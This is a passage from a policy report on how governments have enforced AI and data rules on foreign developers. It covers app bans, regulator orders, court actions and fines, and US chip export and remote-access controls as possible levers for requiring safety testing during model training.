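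ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, 29 days after the order. By then OpenAI had published a fuller explanation of how it used personal data, asked Italian users to confirm their age, and given Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training. That same week it let users everywhere keep their conversations out of training. OpenAI did not credit Italy for this change, but the timing suggests that the order at least sped it up.

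The Garante's fine was much less effective. In December 2024 the regulator fined OpenAI €15 million for breaches that included training ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis, and ordered a six-month publicity campaign. OpenAI said the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue during the period, according to Dataconomy's *Italy slaps OpenAI with a €15M fine over GDPR breach in ChatGPT* (2024). A court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that Europe has issued one fine over generative AI and that none remains in force.

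The court held that Italy was the wrong country to decide the case, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* explains. During the investigation OpenAI had set up a European base in Ireland, and the GDPR normally gives the lead to the regulator where a company has its main EU establishment. OpenAI had raised ten grounds of appeal, and the judge ruled only on the first, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*. Three years after the ban, the court therefore left undecided whether OpenAI had trained ChatGPT lawfully.

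The ban worked because OpenAI lost its Italian users at once and could get them back by making modest changes. An appeal would have taken longer than the negotiation. Delay helped OpenAI when it appealed the fine, because it kept its users throughout.

### DeepSeek in three countries

In January 2025 the Garante asked DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, what personal data it collected and whether it trained its models on them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January, a day after the app had disappeared from the Italian app stores, the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek offered the Garante nothing comparable to OpenAI's changes, although it later promised Italy's competition authority that it would warn users more clearly that its answers could be wrong.

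South Korea achieved more with a milder measure. From 15 February 2025, DeepSeek's app was unavailable in the Korean versions of Apple's and Google's stores, but people who already had it could keep using it and the website stayed open, according to ThaiCERT's *South Korea Temporarily Suspends DeepSeek App Downloads Over Data Protection Concerns* (2025). DeepSeek had recently appointed a representative in Korea and was cooperating with the privacy regulator. The regulator found that the company had transferred users' data and prompts without permission, according to Geo News' *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension* (2025).

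Downloads resumed on 28 April, after 72 days. DeepSeek had revised its privacy policy and published a Korean version, but accepted only some of the regulator's recommendations, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. During the inspection, DeepSeek had also let users opt out of having their prompts used for training.

Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek in May 2025 to stop unlawfully sending Germans' data to China or withdraw its app. When it did neither, she reported the app to Apple and Google in June as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. The act requires app stores to examine such a notice and decide what to do, so she was relying on two American companies to agree with her. DeepSeek announced no concession.

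DeepSeek changed its practices most in the country where it had already chosen to deal with the regulator. None of the three measures stopped people from downloading its open weights.

### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

In early January 2026, people were using Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children and posting them on X. On 10 January, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok. Malaysia followed the next day, and the Philippines soon after. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, saw Southeast Asian governments shifting from regulating AI late to regulating it early.

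Malaysia lifted its block on Grok after 12 days and Indonesia after 22. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) reports that Malaysia's regulator had appointed lawyers to begin proceedings against X and xAI, and restored access once it had confirmed additional safeguards. X promised Indonesia in writing to improve the service and obey local law, and told the government it had restricted some features. Republic World (2026) describes Grok's return to Indonesia as conditional and under strict supervision.

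The two governments deserve only part of the credit. Regulators in Britain and California opened investigations in the same week, and on 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. But Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain found in early February that Grok still sometimes made such images, even when they told it that the person had not consented. On 17 February Ireland's data protection regulator opened an inquiry into the images (Data Protection Commission, 2026).

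The measures X described restricted who could use Grok's image features and what Grok would produce, so xAI did not have to train a new model.

### Europeans' posts and Grok's training

Two years earlier, the same Irish regulator had gone to court over how xAI trained Grok. On 7 May 2024, X began using its European users' public posts to train it. X added protections, including an opt-out, only some months later, and not for all users at once. The Data Protection Commission, which supervises X across the EU because X's European company is in Dublin, asked X to stop or to postpone the next version of Grok. X refused both requests, according to The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024).

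In early August the regulator asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order, the first time it had used this power. Brussels Signal's *X slams 'draconian' Irish demand to cease Grok AI data processing* (2024) dates the application to 6 August, while the regulator gives 8 August. X called the proposed order "draconian", but on 8 August it agreed to suspend its use of the posts. On 4 September it made the promise permanent, and the regulator dropped the case without fining X.

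X gave way within two days but conceded little. The suspension it agreed to covered only European posts that it had processed between 7 May and 1 August, which it said it had already deleted. X could still use later posts by people who had not opted out. The agreement also did not require xAI to retrain or withdraw any model trained on the deleted posts, although the judge had remarked that the data were already "being used to train" Grok (quoted in Data Protection Commission, 2024). xAI released Grok-2 on 13 August, five days after X agreed to the suspension.

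Europeans' posts could have been a small share of the training data. As a rough estimate, if Europeans wrote 100 million posts a day, each 30 tokens long, they would have produced about 260 billion tokens over those 87 days. That is less than 2 percent of the roughly 15 trillion tokens used to train leading models at the time. Recent posts may be especially useful to a chatbot that answers questions about the news, but xAI could clearly train a model without them.

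The regulator succeeded because the Dublin company controlled the posts. The Irish court needed only the power to tell that company what to do with its own data, which is ordinary territorial enforcement. It did not need power over xAI or its computers in the United States.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened a full inquiry in April 2025 into whether X had used Europeans' posts lawfully, a question that was still unresolved. The Commission (2025) described the posts as a "subset" of Grok's training data. The Irish case did not help Americans, whose posts were still being used to train Grok by default in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026).

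The regulator has since started to intervene earlier. In November 2026 X suspended training on information about other people that its AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026). On 4 December the regulator announced that several companies, which it did not name, had dropped plans to train models on private messages reached through AI agents. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) calls these "clear commitments", and the regulator says it will check that the companies keep them. They are more valuable than X's 2024 promise because the companies made them before training, when there was nothing to remove from a finished model.

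### Meta in Brazil and Europe

Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, issued the broadest of the orders about training. On 2 July 2024 it told Meta to stop using personal data from Brazil to train generative AI. According to the law firm Campos Thomaz (2024), the order covered all of Meta's products, included people who did not use them, and set a fine of 50,000 reais for each day Meta failed to comply. The ANPD said Meta had told people too little and had put "excessive and unjustified obstacles" in the way of opting out (Fortune, 2024).

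The ANPD upheld its order on 10 July, and Meta switched off some generative AI features in Brazil while the two sides negotiated. On 30 August, 59 days after the original order, the ANPD lifted the ban in return for a compliance plan. Under the plan, Meta would notify Facebook and Instagram users, explain the training more clearly and tell people about their right to object, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced suspension of preventive measures and approval of compliance plan*. Meta could then train on the posts of adults who did not object.

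The daily fine of about $9,000 can hardly have worried Meta, which took in roughly $135 billion in revenue in 2023, or about $9,000 every two seconds. Meta had more reason to worry about its AI products in Brazil, where it has well over a hundred million users.

In June 2024, a request from Ireland's Data Protection Commission was enough to make Meta pause its plan to train on Europeans' public posts. Meta went ahead in May 2025, after it had given users longer notice, made the objection form easier to use, and improved its filtering and its removal of identifying details, according to the commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). LinkedIn, which told the commission of similar plans in March 2025, reduced the kinds of data it would use and shortened the period they came from. The commission stresses that it has not approved either company's training or found it lawful.

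Meta kept developing models during the European pause, releasing Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025. The regulator kept Europeans' posts out of Meta's training for eleven months but did not prevent any large training runs.

### Product, data and safety practice

| Case | Lever | Time until the company gave ground | Change to the local product | Change to training data | Did it last? |
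|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, Brazil, 2024 | national block, frozen accounts | about 21 days | accounts blocked, representative named | none | X stayed, but did not say whether accounts might return |
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | order to stop processing data | 29 days | age check, fuller privacy notice | Europeans can object | yes, though a court annulled the later fine |
| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | order to stop processing data | no concession to the regulator | app left the stores | none | no promise to keep |
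| DeepSeek, South Korea, 2025 | suspended downloads | 72 days | new privacy policy | users can withhold prompts | only partial from the start |
| DeepSeek, Germany, 2025 | notice to app stores | no announced concession | none announced | none announced | no promise to keep |
| Grok, Malaysia, 2026 | national block | 12 days | image safeguards | none | testers elsewhere found lapses |
| Grok, Indonesia, 2026 | national block | 22 days | some features restricted | none | return is conditional |
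| X, Ireland, 2024 | urgent court application | 2 days at most | none | 87 days of EU posts deleted | yes, but training on later posts could continue |
| Meta, Brazil, 2024 | order to stop training on the data | 59 days | some AI features suspended | users can object | training on other users' posts could resume |

The times run from the order, block or court application to the company's main concession, or to the return of the service if the concession date is unclear. They are only roughly comparable, because some companies had begun negotiating before the start date.

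No company in the table agreed to change its safety practices in training, for example by testing a model for dangerous abilities before finishing it or by guarding the weights better, but none of the orders required this. The cases therefore show that blocks and court orders can change what a developer does, but not whether a developer would accept a demand about safety.

The burden of complying probably matters most, as it does with a condition of sale. A company can build an objection form in a few weeks and can easily delete three months of posts. Handing existing test results to state C would be nearly as easy. Repeating a training run would be much harder, and DeepSeek was willing to lose users in Italy rather than meet far smaller demands.

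The Irish case suggests that C could also restrict training data. If the company's local subsidiary controls data about people in C, C could forbid the subsidiary to send it abroad for training until the company shows that it tests its models. But Meta's experience indicates that this would be weak on its own, because a developer can leave out one country's data and train anyway.

### Getting round a block

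Most national blocks work through internet providers, which refuse to look up a site's address or to pass traffic to it. A virtual private network (VPN) gets around this by sending the user's traffic through another country. Malaysia's block on Grok relied on providers refusing to look up the site's address, and Grok's account on X posted a reply to a user noting that a VPN or a change of settings would easily get around it.

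Brazil tried to close this gap by threatening fines of 50,000 reais a day for anyone who used a VPN to reach X. Moraes had told Apple and Google to remove VPN apps from their stores but withdrew that instruction within hours. On 18 September X became available again to many Brazilians after it moved its traffic to a different network provider. X said the restoration was inadvertent, but Moraes called it defiance and imposed a further daily fine. The block soon took effect again.

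The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the effect of Italy's ChatGPT ban by comparing the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries who used GitHub, a site for sharing code. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. Searches for VPNs and use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose at the same time. This is consistent with the ban disrupting work briefly until people evaded it, though the study covers only programmers, who are better than most people at getting round a block.

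How much these leaks matter depends on what the block is for. If C wants to put pressure on a developer, a leaky block may be enough, because most customers will not bother with a VPN and businesses will not risk breaking the law. The Korean measure left the website open, and DeepSeek still made changes. A leaky block works less well for keeping a dangerous model away from someone planning an attack, because the few people who evade it are the ones C needs to stop.

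### Costs to users and to the state

The suspension of X took away a place where more than 20 million Brazilians read news and argued about politics, a month before local elections. Critics objected that it silenced all of them over what a few accounts had posted. A panel of five Supreme Court judges unanimously upheld the suspension, but one, Luiz Fux, had reservations about penalising people who had no part in the case. Moraes answered that freedom of expression does not include a freedom to attack others, and that a company cannot operate in Brazil while ignoring its courts. Indonesia's minister defended the block on Grok by saying that it protected human rights, because the images violated the dignity of the people in them.

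A block over missing safety tests would be easier to defend in one respect, because it would not depend on what anyone had said. But it could do more damage than the suspension of X. Hospitals, banks and software firms build frontier models into their own products, and they would all lose the service because of a training run they knew nothing about. C should start with something like the Korean suspension, which kept out new users and spared existing ones, and give businesses time to switch before cutting them off. C would also need a court to check the regulator's reasons, since a government that dislikes a chatbot's answers could otherwise use an alleged gap in the test records as an excuse to block it.

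The developer's home state may also retaliate. In July 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Moraes, accusing him of suppressing free speech, and raised its tariffs on many Brazilian goods to 50 percent. Its main reason for the tariffs was the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro, but its other reasons included Brazilian orders to American platforms. It lifted the sanctions on Moraes that December. Brazil's economy is among the dozen or so largest in the world and could absorb the tariffs. A small state that blocked an American developer would have to consider whether its exporters could absorb similar tariffs.

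## Can control of chips, cloud services and money reach training abroad?

A block or a recall comes after a company has finished its model. To train it, the company needs thousands of specialised chips, a data centre to run them in and a great deal of money. A state that controls any of these can stop a training run before it starts, even if the company has no customers in that state and never plans to release the model. The United States has been trying to do this to Chinese developers since October 2022, mainly through export controls on chips.

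### How American law follows a foreign-made chip

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI training chips, and its most advanced ones are made mainly in Taiwan. A chip can go from a Taiwanese factory to a data centre in Malaysia without entering the United States, so an ordinary export control would not apply. The foreign direct product rule fills this gap by extending American export regulations to some goods that foreigners make abroad with American technology. In 2020 the American government used the rule against Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. Any firm that made chips for Huawei with American technology, software or equipment became subject to American controls, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) recounts.

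The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs these controls. For AI chips, the test in BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2024) works as follows:

1. The item must be an advanced chip on the American control list, or one of certain computers and components built around such chips.
2. It must come from American technology. Either someone made it directly with listed technology or software, or it came from a factory where the plant itself, or a major component of it, is a product of such technology.
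3. The seller must know that the item is going to a destination or company that the rule covers. In the 2024 version these were China and certain other countries, and companies with headquarters in China wherever they operate.
4. If all this is true, American regulations apply to the item, and the seller must check whether this particular shipment needs a licence.

Almost every advanced chip meets the second condition. BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024) defines a "major component" as any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. Since all the leading factories use some American machines, one American tester on the production line can be enough to meet the condition. The limits on destination mattered more, but in January 2025 BIS extended the rule for AI chips to the whole world.

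Foreign manufacturers obey mainly because they need American suppliers. If BIS adds a company to its Entity List, anyone sending that company controlled American goods needs a licence. A chip factory that could no longer get software and spare parts for its American machines would soon struggle to operate. The United States can therefore enforce its rules in Taiwan without having to collect a fine there. Ofcom lacked this leverage and failed to make 4chan comply, because the forum needed nothing from Britain.

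States have long disputed whether a machine's country of origin has authority over what foreigners make with it. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from using American technology in equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality, and the administration dropped the measures within months. That is still a good objection, because an American machine that tests chips in a Taiwanese factory has very little connection to a training run in Malaysia. The United States can make a better case by relying on its vital interests, at least when it can point to a military danger.

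### From the diffusion rule to remote access

According to the law firm note *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, American rules have since November 2023 required a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the company receives them elsewhere. But a Chinese developer could still rent chips that somebody else owned in a third country.

The Biden administration tried to deal with this in its last week with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 partners could buy chips without a licence. Most other countries would have had a limit on the total computing power they could import, with easier terms for approved data centres. China, Russia and North Korea could expect a refusal. The rule would also have controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed American models. On 13 May 2025, two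 days before most of the requirements were due to begin, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

The new administration then loosened some of the controls on China itself. In August 2025 it approved sales of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, on condition that the US government received 15 percent of the proceeds. In January 2026 *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) ended the presumption that BIS would refuse licences for the more powerful H200 and replaced it with case-by-case review.

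Policy on rented computing, by contrast, has tightened. BIS's interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide a significant volume of computing to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS will consider applications case by case.

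"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 has a rating of about 15,800, so the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

If each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, as in the earlier example, 760 chips would need just over a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26. Finishing a frontier training run in a few months takes far more chips. An operator cannot get around this by dividing the work among several buildings, because linked data centres count as one.

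The rule also covers what an operator does with chips it already has. If a Malaysian company bought chips for local customers and now wants to rent a large number to a Chinese developer, it needs an American licence. Operators that were already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get one. This is a broad use of American authority, since the chips do not move and no American company need be involved in the rental. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier deals contestable.

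BIS added a separate licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American-owned companies are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments. BIS also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion. A host state that leaves its data centres alone may therefore lose some of its trade and access to chips.

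### Evidence that the controls bite

Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi, usually leaves six months between major releases. According to people familiar with the matter cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), it expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had hoped to release a model with about 3 trillion parameters by the end of 2026, but the new rule could delay it into 2027. According to Ahmed (2026) in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Chinese models could be up to nine months behind their competitors.

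These forecasts were made when the rule was a week old, and some came from unnamed insiders. Chips also explain only part of Z.AI's delay. American companies have become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, and this had already delayed Z.AI.

Suppliers and lenders reacted to the rule at once. Nvidia reportedly stopped shipments to Southeast Asia, and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro were told to suspend theirs to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*). Banks reportedly paused loans for related projects. The hourly rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7 percent, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, as one would expect if Chinese customers were leaving the market.

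Nvidia had already started to impose its own conditions. Earlier in November, it reportedly told foreign cloud companies that at least 51 percent of their revenue had to come from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). So a chip supplier can influence whom its customers serve, even where the law doesn't yet require it.

### Smuggled chips, rented chips and Chinese chips

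*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China despite the restrictions. If each chip, with its share of the cooling and networking, draws about 2 kilowatts, that is about 750,000 chips. Thirty thousand were enough for the training run of 10^26 operations in the first section.

Their public evidence comes from trade statistics. China records 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. Part of this gap is innocent, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where they went next, and many of the servers are ordinary ones that nobody restricts. But servers in the Indonesian and Malaysian figures cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, a price the analysts think only AI servers sell for. The analysts also rely on private sources and sell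 data about this market, so the exact figure should be treated with some caution, but the mismatch is hard to explain without a good deal of smuggling.

Renting was easier than smuggling because it was mostly legal. In July 2026 the American government said that Moonshot had bought systems with Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips and rented time on foreign clouds to help train its models (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). In early November Moonshot was reportedly looking for more Nvidia chips in Europe (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). The November rule covers European data centres too, but Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

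A developer can also use Chinese chips. BIS said in May 2025 that Huawei had developed its Ascend chips in violation of American controls, and that using them would also break the rules. That gives data centre operators in Malaysia a reason to avoid the chips, but it is unlikely to deter operators in Shanghai. Distillation, which trains one model on another's output, also reduces the computing a developer needs. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output to train Chinese ones (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026).

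The controls therefore seem to delay Chinese models without preventing them. A delay helps state C somewhat by giving it more time to prepare its hospitals and power stations. But the controls do not make the developer test the model or guard its weights. They could even discourage testing, since it takes computing power that a developer short of chips would rather spend on training.

### Investors and dollars

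The United States also restricts investment by its citizens and companies in Chinese AI. President Biden ordered this in 2023, and the Treasury's rules took effect in January 2025. An American may not make a covered investment in a Chinese company developing a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences such as DNA. For models trained with more than 10^23 operations, the investor generally has to notify the Treasury. The ban also applies to companies developing models intended for military or mass surveillance use, regardless of the number of training operations.

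Congress wrote the programme into the defence law of December 2025. The law extended the restrictions to countries including Russia and Iran, and gave the Treasury until March 2027 to write new regulations.

The thresholds make an American investor's duties depend on the size of a training run in China, but they do not set a safety standard. A Chinese developer could test its model more carefully than anyone else and still be unable to raise American venture capital. It can also raise money at home, and the 2024 rules exempt publicly traded shares.

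Investment is one of the few means of influence that some smaller countries also have. Funds owned by Qatar and Abu Dhabi have bought stakes in leading American developers. A fund that helps pay for a training run can ask for test results as a term of the deal, even if its government has no jurisdiction over the developer. But most such stakes are small, and a developer that attracts many investors can take money from less demanding ones.

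American power over payments is much greater. Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, spent years claiming to have no headquarters. It said it blocked Americans from its main site, but it quietly kept serving its most valuable American customers and helped some of them hide their locations. It also neglected the required checks against money laundering and let Americans trade with people in Iran. In November 2023 it pleaded guilty to American criminal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion, and its founder, Changpeng Zhao, resigned.

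Zhao lived in the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, but he flew to Seattle to plead guilty. He paid a $50 million fine and later served four months in prison. Clearview, by contrast, has ignored most of its European fines. Binance needed banks and payment companies, and most of these need access to dollars. A large dollar payment usually passes through a bank in the United States, and a foreign bank that deals with a company under American sanctions can lose its own access to dollars. Settling let Binance keep doing business outside the United States.

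Binance's settlement also put independent monitors inside the company to check how it operated. Monitoring is closer to what a safety regulator wants than a fine, because a monitor could read a developer's test records during a training run. A frontier developer that uses dollars to buy chips, rent data centres and raise capital would find it at least as hard as Binance to do without dollars.

Still, Binance had American customers, so the United States had ordinary jurisdiction over the company before it applied any financial pressure. Its jurisdiction over a developer whose only link to the country was a dollar payment would be much weaker. The personal penalty also turned out to depend on politics, since President Trump pardoned Zhao in October 2025.

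### Could a licence require safe training?

American chip controls restrict who can train a large model but barely regulate how they train it. But a government that can refuse an export licence can also attach conditions to one, as BIS already does. In 2024 it created a programme that lets approved data centres abroad receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, the data centres must meet high standards of physical security and cybersecurity, according to *Export License Exception Expanded*. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* reports that the diffusion rule likewise made chips available to buyers who accepted ["safety and security mitigations"].

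The January 2026 rule on sales to China also sets conditions. The buyer must screen its customers to keep out unauthorised remote users, and the applicant must list remote users from China and several other countries. An independent laboratory must examine every shipment, but only to confirm what the chips can do, and the rule does not require anyone to examine the models that a buyer trains on them.

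Guarding the weights would be the easier of the two duties in C's statute to add, because a data centre that already protects its chips from intruders can protect the weights in much the same way. The duty to test for dangerous abilities would fall on the developer, who may only be renting the chips, so the data centre would have to pass it on by contract. The condition might bar the data centre from continuing a run above 10^26 operations unless the developer supplied test results at agreed points.

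BIS could probably justify this under its existing powers, which concern national security and foreign policy. It defends the November rule partly on the grounds that advanced models could help someone develop weapons of mass destruction, so it could easily argue that testing models for that ability serves national security. A condition about copyright or biased answers would be much harder to defend.

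A licence for a continuing service would work better than one for a sale. Chips last for years, and once they have arrived, the exporting state can only threaten to withhold the next shipment. But a cloud company can cut off a customer in the middle of a training run. An American cloud company would also have to obey the US government wherever its data centres were, so the United States could impose the condition based on the company's nationality, without needing the foreign direct product rule.

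Such a condition would reach even the company that keeps its model in-house, because it still needs chips in B. The difficulty for C is that the United States issues the licence.

### Checking what happened on the chips

A safety condition does little unless someone can check whether the company has kept it. An inspector would need to know where the chips are, who is using them, whether the chips are training a large model, and whether the developer has done the required tests.

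Location is the easiest of these to check. A trusted server can send a chip a coded request and time the response. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. A server in Singapore could tell a chip in Malaysia from one in Beijing, as long as nobody could copy the chip's secret key to another machine.

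The cloud company knows who is paying, how many chips the customer rents and for how long, so it would notice a frontier training run. A developer could, however, divide the work among several companies or rent through a front. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder, but BIS has begun to expect cloud companies to do it. Under the diffusion rule, some had to ask whether a customer meant to export the model it was training, according to the Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The November rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in shops and on social media, so someone has to be able to tell these systems from chatbots.

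The tests are the hardest part to verify, because a skipped test leaves no trace in the finished weights. To solve this, the developer can save copies of the model during training and give the inspector a digital fingerprint of each copy when it is saved. The inspector can later choose two consecutive copies and have the developer repeat the training between them. If the result matches, the copies are very probably genuine, and the inspector can test them for dangerous abilities. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme like this in 2023.

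Repeating a few short stretches of training would take little computing power compared with the whole run. But the inspector would need access to the weights, the data and the training methods, which are the developer's most valuable secrets, and a Chinese company would be very unlikely to show them to an American official. An inspector trusted by both governments might be acceptable, as might a sealed computer that reported only whether the records matched. Neither of the American chip rules of 2026 requires this kind of inspection.

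### Who holds the lever

Most countries could not impose such a condition even if they knew how to check it. Making an advanced chip takes American design software, Dutch lithography machines (which print the circuits), Japanese tools and materials, Taiwanese factories and, for the memory, mostly South Korean ones. The governments of these countries can each withhold something hard to replace, but a typical state C only buys the finished chips, so it has no similar leverage.

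A country with a strong position in the chip supply chain may still be too far removed from training runs to use that position to enforce safety rules. A Dutch chipmaking machine prints chips for many customers over many years, so the Netherlands could hardly make the machine's sale depend on how a developer will later test a model. It would need its own version of the US foreign direct product rule and enough political influence to make others follow it. In practice, the Netherlands and Japan have negotiated with the United States to align their controls on chipmaking equipment.

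C's best chance is probably to persuade the United States to put safety conditions in its licences, but it could not count on them to last. In July 2025 Washington dropped licence requirements for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets. That November it suspended for a year a rule extending its controls to the affiliates of listed companies, in exchange for concessions on China's rare earth controls, as Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* reports. A safety condition that annoyed an important trading partner could go the same way. (China has since drafted export controls on its own AI technology, and the United States has used its controls on American-made models, so both governments have more to trade.)

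A serious objection to restricting chip exports is that it encourages rivals to build their own supply chains. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) say the latest restrictions reduce China's access to chips in the short term but give it more reason to develop advanced ones. If China succeeds, it will not need US export licences, and the United States will not be able to use them to impose conditions.

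China would have pursued this goal anyway. It announced a plan for a world-leading chip industry in 2014, four years before Washington began tightening its controls, and Moonshot reportedly had to get round Chinese import controls as well as American export controls to obtain its Blackwell chips. But the American controls force developers that would have preferred Nvidia's chips to buy Huawei's, and those developers' money and their engineers' complaints help Huawei to improve its chips.

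A safety condition should provoke less of this than a refusal does. Tests that cost a developer tens of millions of euros are far cheaper than building a chip industry, which most countries have no prospect of doing. But China has a reason to make its own chips even if the conditions are mild, because Washington can revoke a licence. Conditional licences would therefore work best on developers in countries that are content to depend on American chips, and worst on the Chinese developers at whom Washington aimed the controls.

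## What can the developer's own government and the host country do that others cannot?

The developer's own government can regulate the company because of its nationality, whereas a third country needs some other legal basis. The company's headquarters, directors and main bank accounts are also in its home country, so that government can usually enforce its rules without acting abroad.

The U.S. Supreme Court approved this combination in *Blackmer v. United States* (1932). Harry Blackmer, an American oil executive, had moved to France and refused to come home to testify about the Teapot Dome bribery scandal. The trial court fined him $60,000 and took the money from property he still had in the United States. The Supreme Court held that American law still bound him in Paris because he was a citizen.

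### An American company in the Gulf

The Emirati company G42 is building a very large data centre project in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI as a partner. If an American developer trained a frontier model there, Congress could require tests during training, and the developer would have to answer in an American court for skipping them.

Under *Morrison*, Congress would have to state in the statute that it applies abroad. In 1991 the Supreme Court held that the American law against job discrimination did not protect an American who worked for an American oil company in Saudi Arabia. Congress extended the law abroad within months. It now covers Americans who work abroad for American companies, or for foreign companies that those companies control, unless obeying it would break the law of the country where they work. A statute on training could use similar wording, but the exception would let a host state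 exempt developers by passing a conflicting law.

The developer might instead have an Emirati subsidiary carry out the run. International law would usually treat the subsidiary as Emirati because it is incorporated in the UAE. The United States could still order the American parent to make its subsidiary comply, but the host may resist. In 1965 the American government told the truck-trailer maker Fruehauf to stop its French subsidiary from supplying trailers bound for China. A French court appointed an administrator to run the subsidiary, and he delivered the trailers.

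A frontier developer would find it hard to escape its home state's control by training through a foreign subsidiary. The subsidiary would need the parent's code, staff and earlier models, and the parent can withhold all of them if its government tells it to.

### Nineteen days in June

A developer's home state can act quickly. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner could have access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The rule covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. According to Mayer Brown's note *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could get round the models' safeguards and use the models to find and exploit unknown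 software flaws.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought the weakness was minor and common to other models. Anthropic still obeyed at once. It could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June the department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and some trusted partners from the rule on Mythos 5. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the department lifted the controls on both models four days later and that Fable 5 was back online worldwide on 1 July. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to the German broadcaster DW.

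No other government has made a frontier developer withdraw a model worldwide, let alone in a day. In December, the European Commission was still assessing answers to its questions.

The letter dealt with access to finished models, but the same power could be used to affect training. Many researchers at American laboratories are foreigners, and a developer could hardly continue a training run if they had to stop working on it. If giving a foreigner access to a model is an export, then copying a half-trained model to a data centre in Abu Dhabi surely is too. The department could refuse to license that copy until it had seen test results.

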